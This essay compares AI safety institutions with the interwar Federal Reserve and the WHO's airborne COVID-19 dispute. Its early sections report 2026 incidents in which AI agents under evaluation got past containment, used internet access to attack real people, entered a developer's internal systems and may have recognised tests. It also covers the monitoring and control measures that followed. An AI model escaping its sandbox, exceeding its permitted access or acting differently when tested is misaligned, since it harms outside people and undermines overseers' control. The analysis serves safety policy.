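OpenAI took its largest early step on August 18, four weeks after it accepted responsibility, when it paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also now halts any process that causes an alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation had continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

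A smaller failure soon tested the new approach. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The pause is some of the best evidence that the company had learned something, because it had carried on after seeing unauthorized internet access in May. The failure also shows that the containment measures introduced over the summer were not yet reliable.

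On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The most advanced models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review departs furthest from the old assumption, because it requires OpenAI to justify giving its own employees access.

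OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before training continues, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By December it was proposing that all leading developers show that their safeguards are adequate before building models beyond agreed levels of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not specified the levels or how a company would pass the checks.

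AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. On October 1, about nine weeks after discovering the problem, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

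AISI also studied the incident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute wrote a further letter, dated November 29, about the limits of current safety techniques.

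Other governments have begun to treat tests as a hazard too, and Australia's now has guidance entitled *Securing AI testing environments*.

### A wrong threat model or poor security

On one reading, these bodies had the wrong threat model. They expected harm to come through customers, so they put their best safeguards where customers were. When agents caused harm from inside the tests, the bodies changed their rules within about four months, far faster than the interwar Federal Reserve changed its views on credit. AISI drew this lesson itself in August, when it wrote that harm may arise from agents in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

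On the other reading, the theory was sound and ordinary security failed. Everyone already knew that a hacking test should stay inside its limits, but engineers left connections open, overlooked alerts and monitored too little, as engineers in many industries have done. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, responded to AISI's incident by urging organizations to follow established security fundamentals. But he also said that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

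The three best-documented incidents do not all support the same reading:

| Incident | Limit the testers intended | What went wrong | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet access | Agents got past the controls, and staff let tests continue after warnings | Both |
| AISI | Internet access for finding tools only | Testers had no technical barrier against other uses | Wrong threat model |
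| Irregular | No internet access | A mistake in the setup left access open | Failed security |

Irregular's case can be explained without a new theory of AI, because the testers had tried to isolate the models and a correct setup would have prevented the attack. At AISI, by contrast, the agents did not break out of the sandbox, and internet access worked as staff had intended. Staff had not expected agents to use that access against real people, so they had built nothing to stop them.

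OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its controls failed, which is a security problem. But the company also monitored unreleased models less closely than released ones, even though the unreleased models were sometimes more capable and OpenAI was asking them to attack computers. That choice makes sense if the danger lies with outside users, but it may have had a simpler cause, since monitoring costs money and slows research. Staff could have known that the tests were risky and still put off the expense, in which case a better threat model would have made less difference.

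CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's own conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. This counts against a purely security-based reading, because security barriers can explain why an agent stayed inside but not why so many agents tried to leave. They tried partly because training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If OpenAI had only repaired the barriers, it might have kept training models to look for new gaps.

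The wrong assumption seems to have mattered most in decisions about where to use existing security measures. OpenAI knew how to monitor a model's reasoning, and AISI already had finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations. Neither needed a scientific discovery to prevent its incident, and both could correct the mistake quickly partly because they only had to extend familiar methods to a new place.

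### What remains of the assumption

The old assumption was partly right, because a released model can reach millions of people, some of whom want to do harm, and a company cannot easily watch all of them. Pre-release tests remained as useful as before for finding that kind of danger, but the incidents made it harder to defend treating the period before release as safe.

Public policy has changed less than the companies' internal rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework weeks after the breaches, but it still concerns tests before release. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

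Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the British government on September 4 about the Hugging Face breach. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident ministers were that developers carry out sufficiently robust safety evaluations before deployment. But the breach happened during such an evaluation, and a more demanding one might have given the agents more reason to cheat. She also asked about containment, incident reporting and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, so her letter did not rest only on the assumption that danger begins at release.

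Outsiders still depend on developers to learn what happens before release, and AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the company's released models, but it applies to internal models only "in some cases", where those models might get around human oversight. The new review before staff use is OpenAI's own process, and the company can change it.

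The response to the incidents could lead to a new assumption, that a model is safe as long as it has no internet access. Offline training would have blocked the route to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems, which hold valuable secrets and the tools for building later models. A safety body that concentrated on internet access would be preparing for a repeat of the last incident and might neglect the risk to those internal systems.

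Tighter limits also reduce what evaluators can learn. AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, and found behavior it had not expected. If every test runs offline, evaluators will see less of what agents do when they can reach real people, and even a long run of tests without incident will provide little evidence about it. Simulations like those AISI ran in September can provide some of the missing evidence. They are less informative if a model can tell that the people in them are not real, and AISI has not yet established how well Mythos 5 could distinguish real people from simulated ones in July.

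## Where the comparison with the Federal Reserve holds and where it fails

The case for worrying that AI safety bodies could repeat the Federal Reserve's mistake is an argument by analogy:

1. The Fed failed between 1929 and 1933 largely because of its theory.
2. The theory lasted because of features that other institutions can share.
3. AI safety bodies share enough of those features.
4. Therefore AI safety bodies run a similar risk.

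The argument works only if all three premises are true. If their probabilities are 75, 90 and 50 percent, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about one in three (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.34).

### Testing the premises

Much of the evidence about the Fed shows that tight money did the damage, not that a theory caused the tight money. *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (Bernanke 2002) reviews four episodes in which money tightened or eased for reasons largely unrelated to current business conditions. The Fed tightened in 1928 to restrain stock speculation and in October 1931 to defend gold. It bought securities in 1932 under pressure from Congress. Early in 1933 it lost gold because investors feared that the new president would devalue the dollar. Each time, output and prices responded as a monetary explanation of the Depression predicts. But tight money would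 have done the same harm if the Fed had maintained it to please bankers.

Congress shared the Fed's ideas but was organized differently, so comparing the two helps separate the effects of ideas from those of structure. In 1932, Congress passed one of the largest peacetime tax increases in American history, a few months after the Fed had raised its discount rate while unemployment was about 16 percent. In *Rowing Together*, Romer (2026) traces both decisions to a common belief in the gold standard and balanced budgets. Congress had no Reserve Banks that could opt out, and it had not lost a leader like Benjamin Strong. This favors ideas as the explanation, although these ideas concerned gold and budgets more than real bills.

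In the 1970s, a central committee set policy for the whole system, yet officials again underestimated what monetary policy could do. Politics also played a part. Romer writes that Arthur Burns gave in to President Nixon's demands for expansion before an election. On balance, theory was probably the main cause of the Fed's inaction in 1930 and its retreat in 1932, though perhaps not of its tightening in the autumn of 1931.

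Other institutions can share the features that kept the Fed's mistaken theory alive. Any institution whose actions determine what it observes can end up in a self-confirming equilibrium, where its observations fit its theory even if the theory is wrong. But this is only a possibility, and some of what protected the Fed's theory, such as its gold requirement, has no counterpart in AI.

Most of the argument therefore depends on how closely AI safety bodies resemble the Fed, and here the record is mixed:

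| Feature that helped the Fed's theory last | Do AI safety bodies share it? |
|---|---|
| The theory determined what officials measured | Largely, because lists of hazards determine most of the tests |
| The main gauges could look good while danger grew | Yes, although staff know that models may recognize tests |
| Leading outside experts shared the theory | Partly, because many staff come from one community, but its members disagree about the danger |
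| Officials seldom revised the theory | No, companies revise their frameworks often, though not always because of new evidence about harm |

AISI is also frank about the limits of its methods. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. But an institution can doubt its methods and still be sure it has identified the right dangers. The Reserve Bank heads who opposed Harrison in 1930 expected very little of monetary policy, yet they were quite sure they knew what had caused the slump. An admission that AISI might be looking for the wrong dangers would be stronger evidence against lock-in.

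The argument supports only a modest conclusion, that AI safety bodies could keep a wrong theory for a long time without noticing. It does not show how likely this is, or that any of them has a wrong theory now. The conclusion would hold even if gold had caused all of the Fed's failure, because a testing body whose list omits a hazard would still learn nothing about that hazard from its standard tests. The Fed's history adds a real case in which capable people with plenty of data behaved much as the models predict.

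### Differences between the cases

The Fed's policy made the Depression worse, but a government institute does not make an AI model more dangerous by misjudging it. The institute's mistakes should therefore do less harm, unless other people rely on it. Bernanke describes how, before the Fed existed, city banks handled panics by forming clearinghouses, which could suspend cash withdrawals while the stronger members worked out which banks were sound and lent to them. Once the Fed was created, the large banks no longer felt responsible for protecting small ones, so when it failed to act, the country was in some ways worse protected than before 1914. A safety institute could do similar harm if companies or legislators took its tests as a reason to drop other precautions, though nobody has measured how far they do.

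Some AI bodies also do more than advise. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the voluntary American testing process as a de facto licensing system. Lab safety teams work for the companies that create the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for resting entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from vendors they have chosen. This is slightly overstated, because AISI does its own testing, though it also needs the companies' consent. In the incidents of 2026, the testing itself caused harm. The difference between acting and advising is therefore reassuring about government institutes when they only advise, but much less reassuring about companies.

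The difference in data makes the AI bodies' position worse. Fed officials received new figures on prices, production and bank failures every month, and could have changed course while the damage was still small. Some AI harms also give warnings, as the incidents of 2026 did, but the worst might happen without a smaller version first. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year if a body's threat model is wrong, and a 0.2 percent chance if it is right. These figures are invented. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees five quiet years should become only 52 percent confident that the threat model is right:

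0.998⁵ / (0.998⁵ + 0.98⁵) = 0.52

After thirty-five quiet years, the figure would still be only about 65 percent, so a safety body may have to wait decades for its record to settle the question.

Fed officials also had better ideas available, in Bagehot's rule for bank runs and the quantity theory of money. People who study the dangers of AI have no equivalent, and they disagree about whether to worry most about criminals, the models themselves or a gradual loss of human influence. This makes a mistaken threat model more likely and easier to excuse. It also makes complete lock-in somewhat less likely, since staff who know several rival accounts are more likely to notice evidence for one of them. A safety institution can also choose measures that make sense on more than one account, such as better monitoring inside companies, which could catch both a malicious employee and a misaligned model.

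The Fed was one system, and AI has many safety bodies. Romer doubts that numbers protect anyone, and notes that other countries copied American mistakes in the early 1930s and again in the 1970s. Several bodies help only if they make different errors. If the errors of n equally reliable bodies have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of their judgments is as accurate as the average of

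n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. Eleven national institutes with unrelated errors would count as eleven. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as fewer than two (11 / 6 = 1.8). Nobody knows the real correlation, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that British officials often helped to set up the other institutes, and several of these use AISI's software.

We can learn a great deal by comparing the results of different policies. China, which was on a silver standard, was hardly affected by the Depression from 1929 to 1931. Britain left gold in September 1931, and its slump bottomed out a year later. France stayed on gold, and its slump did not bottom out until April 1935. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz pointed out this pattern in 1963, far too late to help those countries, and Bernanke lists later studies that confirmed it for larger groups of countries. AI safety bodies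 could make such comparisons sooner if they deliberately kept some of their methods different and published the results.

Because AI develops quickly, a mistake about it may show within months, and the companies changed important rules within four months of the July incidents. But a correct theory can also go out of date that quickly, as AISI's judgment about internet access did. Banking rules go out of date too, but more slowly. In *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (Barr, 2025), Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, argues that rules weaken when they are not updated, because financial activity moves to places they do not cover. The banking reforms of the 1930s brought several calm decades before this became a serious problem. An AI safety body could fall behind if it stopped looking for new hazards for even one year.

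### Selection and hindsight

The interwar Fed is useful for studying how an institution keeps a wrong theory, but not for estimating how often institutions that keep their theories are wrong. People study it because it failed, while stubborn institutions that turned out to be right attract less attention. A list of famous cases therefore makes stubbornness look worse than it is. Imagine 100 institutions that kept their theories under pressure, of which 10 were wrong. If historians write about all 10 failures and only two of the 90 successes, 83 percent of the known cases will be failures, even though only 10 percent of the institutions were wrong.

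People do remember Paul Volcker's Fed as a success. In October 1979 Volcker began a campaign against inflation, and within months the federal funds rate, at which banks lend reserves to each other overnight, had risen by more than six percentage points. Unemployment climbed. According to a former Fed policymaker in Brookings' *Comments on "The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History"* (2013), Volcker largely ignored his staff's forecasts because they had been so poor. Inflation fell from over 10 percent in 1979 to less than 4 percent in 1983, but in 1981 he might have looked like one more central banker who clung to his theory while the economy suffered.

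Volcker held his views as firmly as Harrison's opponents held theirs. The difference is that Volcker's theory implied that inflation would fall if money stayed tight long enough, and he kept it tight long enough to find out. He also eased policy in the autumn of 1982, before inflation had fallen as far as he wanted, because the recession was deepening and financial stability was at risk.

Selection bias is less of a problem for comparisons within the Depression. The studies of Mississippi and of countries on and off gold include the places that did well, so their results don't depend on choosing a failure to study. But they are evidence about the policies, and we can't use them to estimate how often institutions become locked in.

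Hindsight is a separate problem, because the mistakes of 1930 look obvious to people who know what happened in 1933. Forecasting groups at Harvard and Yale failed to predict the Depression. Mathy and Zhao (2023), in *Could Diffusion Indexes Have Forecasted the Great Depression?*, note that earlier studies generally found it could not be forecast, even with the statistical methods of the 1980s. They tried a simpler tool, the diffusion index, which is the share of economic series that are rising. A low value suggests a recession. They calculated each forecast using only earlier data.

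Their results suggest that an observer could have forecast the 1929 downturn months before the stock market crash. But they acknowledge that they chose some of the data series using knowledge that nobody had in the 1930s. Production figures were also more useful than monetary ones, so an official who had followed the quantity theorists' indicators might not have foreseen the slump any sooner.

The Fed could have responded to what had already happened without a forecast. In the summer of 1930, an official could have known that production and prices were falling and that some economists blamed a shortage of money, but not how long the slump would last. He also could not have been sure that large purchases would help, because the recoveries of the 1920s fitted both theories. Opposing Harrison that July was a mistake a reasonable person could have made. Uncertainty was a much weaker excuse by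 early 1931, after hundreds of banks had closed, Currie had finished his thesis on the money stock, and the Atlanta Fed had shown what emergency lending could do.

The former policymaker suggests comparing the harm from being wrong in each direction, which allows an institution to act without knowing which theory is right. The official in the earlier example was 90 percent sure that past excess had caused the slump, and thought that purchases would raise the chance of recovery by only six percentage points. He should still have supported them if the benefit of a recovery was more than about 17 times the harm the purchases might do (1 / 0.06 = 16.7). With prices falling, the danger of inflation was small. A central bank could have made a better decision in 1930 while still holding the wrong theory. An AI safety body can likewise guard against a danger it considers unlikely, if the harm would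 be great and the precaution has few drawbacks.

### Giving up a true theory

An institution that is too anxious to avoid repeating the Fed's mistake may drop a correct theory. Economic policymakers have dropped a sound theory before. *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (Romer and Romer, 2002) finds that officials in the 1950s had a crude but basically sound view of the economy. In the 1960s, policymakers replaced it with a more sophisticated but deeply flawed model, built on a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Anyone watching in 1965 would probably have taken the new model for progress. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose from just over 1 percent that year to about 5 percent by the end of 1971.

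A quiet period can also make a true theory look out of date. After years of low inflation, the Fed revised its policy framework in 2020 to give more weight to employment. Romer writes that officials believed they could run a very strong economy with little effect on prices. Inflation then reached its highest level since the 1970s, and the Fed kept its interest rate at zero for about a year after the rise began. The Fed returned to a more conventional framework in August 2025.

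Barr describes something similar in bank regulation. People forget crises, the rules begin to look like a burden, and the industry lobbies against them. In the 1980s Congress and regulators let savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, move into riskier business, and allowed weak ones to stay open. The cleanup cost $160 billion. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the head of one regulatory agency posed with a chainsaw to show he was keen to cut regulations. Barr is arguing for strict regulation, and he accepts that these crises had several causes, but the savings and loan crisis is hard to explain without the loosened rules.

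How readily an institution should abandon a theory depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the theory is true, D the cost of dropping it if it is true, and K the cost of keeping it if it is false. Dropping it has the lower expected cost when

p < K / (K + D)

If wrongly dropping a theory of danger would do nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, an institution should keep the theory until its confidence in it falls below 10 percent. If the harms are reversed, the threshold is 90 percent. For the Fed in 1931, wrongly keeping its theory was probably far more harmful than wrongly dropping it would have been. For a threat model that justifies protecting dangerous biological information, wrongly dropping it may be worse, because nobody can recover the information once it has spread.

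A safety body can often add a new hazard to its list without dropping the old ones. Testing for an imaginary danger wastes some staff time, while dropping a real one from the list could be disastrous. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for dropping a hazard than for adding one. By this standard, OpenAI needed stronger evidence to drop persuasion in 2025 than Google DeepMind needed to add manipulation five months later.

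A longer list of dangers doesn't help when protecting against one makes another worse, because someone still has to judge which is greater. The Fed had always counted speculation as a hazard, and officials refused to expand the money supply partly to guard against it. Similarly, restricting powerful AI models to a few companies makes misuse harder but also concentrates power.

### What the Fed had learned by 2008

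At Friedman's birthday celebration in 2002, Bernanke apologized on the Fed's behalf to him and Schwartz for the Depression. He said, "You're right, we did it. We're very sorry," and promised that the Fed would not do it again. He was chairman of the Fed six years later, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

The Fed cut the federal funds rate from over 5 percent to near zero by late 2008. Officials did not take low interest rates as proof that they had done enough. The Fed then began quantitative easing, which means buying large amounts of bonds with newly created reserves. Congress approved money to stabilize the banks and passed a large program of tax cuts and spending. Output stopped falling in the second quarter of 2009, whereas the contraction that began in August 1929 lasted until March 1933.

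The response is good evidence that an institution can learn, but more had changed than its theory. The dollar was no longer tied to gold, the Board was much stronger, and the government insured bank deposits. Officials had learned more about responding to a crisis than about seeing one coming. The former policymaker admits that he and his colleagues became overconfident during the calm years before the crisis and missed the growth of dangerous debt.

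Some of the old arguments also returned. Romer and Romer quote a Reserve Bank president who asked, after the crisis, why the Fed would "shovel billions in additional liquidity" into the economy when so much was already lying idle. John Calkins had said much the same in 1930. But such views no longer decided policy. The Fed made further purchases as it saw that the earlier ones had not caused inflation.

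The response of 2008 came 75 years after the bank closures of 1933 and 45 years after Friedman and Schwartz's book. Roosevelt corrected the policy long before the Fed corrected its theory. In 1933 he took the dollar off gold and, bypassing the Fed, had the Treasury expand the money supply, which grew by 20 percent by the end of 1934. The Fed learned largely through universities and a change of generations. Bernanke first read Friedman and Schwartz's book as a graduate student, long after the officials it criticized had left the Fed.

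Friedman and Schwartz could write that history because the Fed's minutes, letters and statistics had survived, including many that no one had used before. People who want to learn from today's American AI testing may have fewer records to study, because the government's center no longer publishes its research.

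## When dissent corrects an institution and when it does not

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz published their criticism of the Federal Reserve thirty years after the worst bank failures of the Depression. Other critics, some of whom worked for the Fed, had spoken up while the money stock was still falling.

A critic is more likely to correct an institution if she has a rival theory, her own data, and a position from which the people she criticizes cannot remove her. A rival theory helps because colleagues can explain away one bad result more easily than they can dismiss an account that explains many. She benefits from having her own data because the measurements an institution usually relies on tend to support its usual theory.

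### Carl Snyder at the New York Fed

Snyder, whose figures gave the quantity theory much of its support in the 1920s, was largely self-taught. He reported on finance for newspapers before joining the New York Reserve Bank in 1920, and by 1928 he was president of the American Statistical Association. Benjamin Strong was close to him but called his preoccupation with stable prices the "Snyder complex". In 1923 Strong told him that the bank's job was credit, not prices.

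Snyder called for expansion when it could have helped. In September 1930 he told the bank's officers that bank credit had hardly changed since 1928 and had fallen since 1929. He said the Fed should buy more securities to fight the deflation. On April 29, 1932, during the Fed's large purchases, he urged George Harrison to convince the markets that the Fed would "buy until the tide turns". The Fed ended the purchase program that summer.

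Snyder kept his post until he retired in 1935, so he was secure enough to keep objecting. But he had no vote, and his influence had been declining since the mid-1920s. His theory weakened his dissent more than either of these did.

He started from Fisher's equation, MV = PT. His monthly figures showed that V and T rose and fell together over the business cycle. After allowing for the long-run growth of trade, he could therefore treat V/T as a constant, K, and the equation becomes

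P = KM

so prices move in proportion to money. But if a change in money goes entirely into prices, it is unclear how a shortage of money causes a slump, or how creating more would put anyone back to work. Fisher had an explanation, that interest rates adjust slowly when prices change. Snyder mostly pointed out that falling prices and depressions went together.

In 1930 he also changed his measure of M. He had always used demand deposits, the money in checking accounts, but he thought the stock market boom had made those figures "artificial", so he switched to banks' total loans and investments, which he called bank credit. The new series also fitted the price level better in the late 1920s. The two measures often move together, but they can diverge. If a customer moves $100 from checking to savings, demand deposits fall by $100 and the bank's loans stay the same.

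Lauchlin Currie's book of 1934 criticized this use of bank credit to measure money. His figures show how much difference it made:

| Period | Growth of bank credit | Growth of money | Growth under Snyder's 4 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years to 1929 | 13.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 1930 and 1931 | 1.0% | about −10% | 8.2% |

The measure Snyder had just adopted showed slightly too much expansion in the late 1920s, then growth about 7 percentage points below his rule in the first two years of the slump. The shortfall was about 18 points on the measure he had given up, which also showed money growing too slowly even before the crash. Currie thought the word "credit" had also misled the Fed. Officials took a theory that economists had developed for money and applied it to bank loans, and none of the Fed's publications contained a series on money.

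The change also brought Snyder closer to the people he was arguing against. In January 1932 he read out his rules of the business cycle at a University of Chicago conference. He said that depressions always follow over-expansion and "excited speculation", and that cheap money cannot start a recovery by itself. James McDougal or George Norris could have agreed with both. Snyder added that recovery was impossible until credit stopped contracting, but he did not explain how the Fed could stop the contraction.

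The other economists saw problems with Snyder's rules. Arthur Marget of the University of Minnesota objected that correlations were "not a theory". Chester Phillips of the University of Iowa pointed out that prices had barely moved in the 1920s, although under Snyder's rules booms raise prices. Snyder replied that the usual indexes left out wages, real estate and shares. Even Fisher, who admired his work, remarked that Snyder had chosen his data "in one way and another" to get a good fit.

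At the same conference, 24 economists signed a telegram to President Hoover calling for bold open market purchases and public works. Its drafters included Jacob Viner and John Williams, who rejected the real bills doctrine but were not strict quantity theorists. They thought a larger money supply was necessary for recovery but might not be enough, so the government should also spend. The Fed began its large purchases about three months later, mainly under pressure from Congress, and there is no clear sign that the telegram influenced the decision. Viner and Williams gained influence over the next few years, when Viner became an adviser to the Treasury and Williams to the New York Fed.

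Currie's figures would have strengthened Snyder's case, but it might still have failed. Benjamin Anderson, who had been chief economist of Chase Bank in the 1920s, had all of those figures when he reviewed Currie's book in 1935, and he answered that he cared about the quality of bank loans, not the quantity of deposits. Many officials also did not yet think of the country's bank deposits as depending on reserves that the Fed could create.

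Changed circumstances made that idea much harder to resist. After the Second World War the Fed was still holding down the interest rate on government debt for the Treasury, so it had to buy whatever securities the banks wanted to sell. When the Korean War intensified in late 1950 and people feared inflation, the banks sold. The Fed's purchases plainly added to the banks' reserves, which allowed the banks to expand their loans and deposits. Marriner Eccles, who had said in 1935 that the Fed could not push on a string, now described the Fed as an engine of inflation.

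### The Reserve Banks as a home for dissent

A 1951 agreement with the Treasury freed the Fed from supporting the price of government debt. Bordo and Prescott argue that over the next three decades the regional Reserve Banks became an important way for new ideas to enter the system.

The St. Louis Reserve Bank was the most persistent dissenter. Its president, D. C. Johns, felt the Board was ignoring him, and in 1958 he hired Homer Jones, who had taught Milton Friedman, to run the bank's research. The Fed then judged its policy by short-term interest rates and "free reserves", which are banks' excess reserves minus what they owe the Fed. These measures closely resembled the Riefler-Burgess gauges. Jones's economists argued that the measures were misleading and that the Fed should watch the money stock instead, a position known as monetarism. They supported their argument first with charts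 and later with statistical tests.

Some governors in Washington wanted to silence them. William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chairman until 1970, refused, although he had little interest in economic theory. His successor, Arthur Burns, was less tolerant, and under him the Board began to review what the Reserve Banks published. Darryl Francis, then president of the St. Louis bank, resisted the pressure with the support of his own directors. A dissenting official in an ordinary government department would have had no directors to support him.

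Dissent at St. Louis also outlasted the people who began it. Malcolm Bryan, president of the Atlanta bank, held similar views in the 1950s and early 1960s, but those views disappeared from Atlanta when he retired. St. Louis had successive presidents who agreed with Jones, and a research department with close ties to academic monetarists.

The dissenters at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis began by changing their own minds. In 1970 the bank formed a group, including Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace, to build a statistical model that would calculate the best policy. The group then read a draft paper by the economist Robert Lucas, which implied that people change their expectations, and so their behavior, when policy changes, and that past data therefore cannot reliably predict the results of a new policy. The group saw that this undermined its project. Sargent and Wallace went on to develop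 the theory of rational expectations, in which people use what they know about policy to predict its effects.

The regional Reserve Banks did little to correct the Fed in 1930, partly because each could refuse to join in purchases, so disagreement was enough to prevent action. After 1935 the twelve banks shared five votes on a committee of twelve. A bank that disagreed could argue and publish its views, but it couldn't stop the others from acting.

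The Reserve Banks' leaders and staff had changed too. In 1930 most of the banks' heads shared one theory, so having twelve banks added little variety of opinion. By 1961 six of the twelve presidents were professional economists, and the banks were recruiting from universities whose economists disagreed with one another. Martin gave the presidents a reason to form their own views when he abolished the small executive committee that had made most decisions. From 1955 all twelve attended regular policy meetings and needed staff who could prepare them.

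Independence protects whatever ideas an institution holds. The St. Louis bank also dissented, in a sense, in 1930, when it restricted emergency lending while the Atlanta bank lent freely. Bordo and Prescott mostly describe ideas that the Fed later adopted, and Prescott has worked for two of the banks they praise. A full list of the ideas the Reserve Banks have championed would probably include more mistakes.

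### Why high inflation lasted anyway

The St. Louis Fed had a theory, data and secure standing by the mid-1960s, but the Federal Reserve did not act decisively against inflation until October 1979. Policymakers revised their views several times in between, but Romer and Romer find that for much of the 1970s these revisions replaced one flawed model with another.

Around 1970 officials stopped believing that a little more inflation would permanently lower unemployment. They accepted Friedman's argument that unemployment has a "natural rate", and that inflation keeps rising if policy holds unemployment below it. But they thought this rate was much lower than most later estimates. Romer (2005), in *Commentary*, infers their estimates from the Fed's internal forecasts. For example, if the staff expected inflation to fall while unemployment was 5 percent, they must have put the natural rate below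 5 percent. The implied rate averaged 3.1 percent in Burns's first five years as chairman, compared with 8.0 percent under Paul Volcker. The method assumes that only unemployment affects the inflation forecast, which Romer calls "somewhat heroic", but the difference is very large.

This error led to another. If the natural rate were about 3 percent, unemployment of 6 percent, roughly its level in 1971, should have brought inflation down quickly. When inflation stayed high, Burns could have concluded that the natural rate was closer to 6 percent. Instead, he came to believe that unemployment hardly affected inflation, which let him keep the low estimate.

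The economist Allan Meltzer gives politics more of the blame. He argues that officials knew their policy was inflationary but felt obliged to support the government's spending and its wish for low unemployment. Romer answers that if officials had known this, their private forecasts should have been fairly accurate. But the staff underestimated inflation two quarters ahead by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and errors of 4 points or more were common in Burns's early years. This is good evidence that the staff believed in the policy, though Burns may have thought differently.

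Romer accepts more of Meltzer's case for the late 1960s. Martin still had sensible views about inflation then, and he held the strongest position in the system. He did not use it to dissent, apparently because he did not think it right to press his own views when so many people around him had adopted the new economics.

The Fed also adopted part of the monetarists' advice and carried it out badly. In the 1970s it set targets for money growth but tried to reach them by adjusting interest rates, using estimates of how much money people would want to hold. New financial products made those estimates unreliable, and the Fed kept missing its targets. It also tried to reduce inflation gradually, as Friedman himself had suggested. But each time a recession began, the Fed gave in to political pressure and eased policy, and inflation then rose higher than before.

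Economists in Minneapolis explained that gradualism failed because people had seen the Fed back down and expected it to do so again, so they kept raising wages and prices. The Fed would not have learned this from monetarism alone, so it helped to have more than one group of dissenters. Volcker drew on monetarism when he announced that he would target the money supply and let interest rates move freely. The ideas had survived for some twenty years at institutions that could not impose them before a chairman was willing to use them.

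### The dispute over airborne COVID-19

In early 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets and contaminated surfaces. *How did we get here*, a history of the terms, describes the distinction behind this claim. Droplets were particles more than 5 or 10 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter), which supposedly fell to the ground within one or two meters. Aerosols were smaller and could float. People can protect themselves from droplets by keeping their distance, washing their hands and cleaning surfaces, but they need ventilation and better masks to protect themselves from aerosols.

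The cutoff does not fit the physics, because many particles that the rule classed as droplets could drift across a room. In still air, a 5-micron drop of water takes more than half an hour to fall 1.5 meters to the floor, and a 100-micron drop takes about six seconds. Evaporation and air currents can keep both in the air for longer.

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the mistake to a reaction against doctors' centuries-old mistaken belief that bad air caused disease. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an American public health official, was trying to persuade people that contact mattered more, and he judged airborne infection very unlikely. His view became standard, and for five decades experts thought airborne spread was negligible for every major respiratory disease, until researchers demonstrated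 it for tuberculosis in 1962.

The main evidence for droplets was that most people caught COVID-19 from someone close to them. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so the droplet and aerosol theories both predict this. Outbreaks among people who had shared a badly ventilated room without being close together would have been more informative. Laboratory results were also more informative. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes evidence available in 2020 that the virus could survive in air for hours, and reports that almost everyone who had tried by then to grow it from surfaces had failed.

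Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, organized 36 experts to petition WHO. The dates below come from *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*, her group's account (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues), and from Jimenez and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 28, 2020 | WHO announces on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" |
| April 1–3, 2020 | The 36 experts send their petition and hold a tense call with WHO |
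| April 16, 2020 | WHO replies that airborne spread is mainly limited to certain medical procedures |
| July 6, 2020 | A journal publishes an open letter with more than 200 supporters, after two others rejected it |
| July 7, 2020 | WHO acknowledges "evidence emerging" of airborne spread |
| April 30, 2021 | WHO describes spread through aerosols as important |
| December 23, 2021 | A WHO web page describes airborne spread at both short and long range |

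One reviewer who rejected the letter argued that cases were falling in countries that had taken no measures against airborne spread. But those countries had taken other measures, including keeping people apart, which would reduce infections whether or not the disease was airborne.

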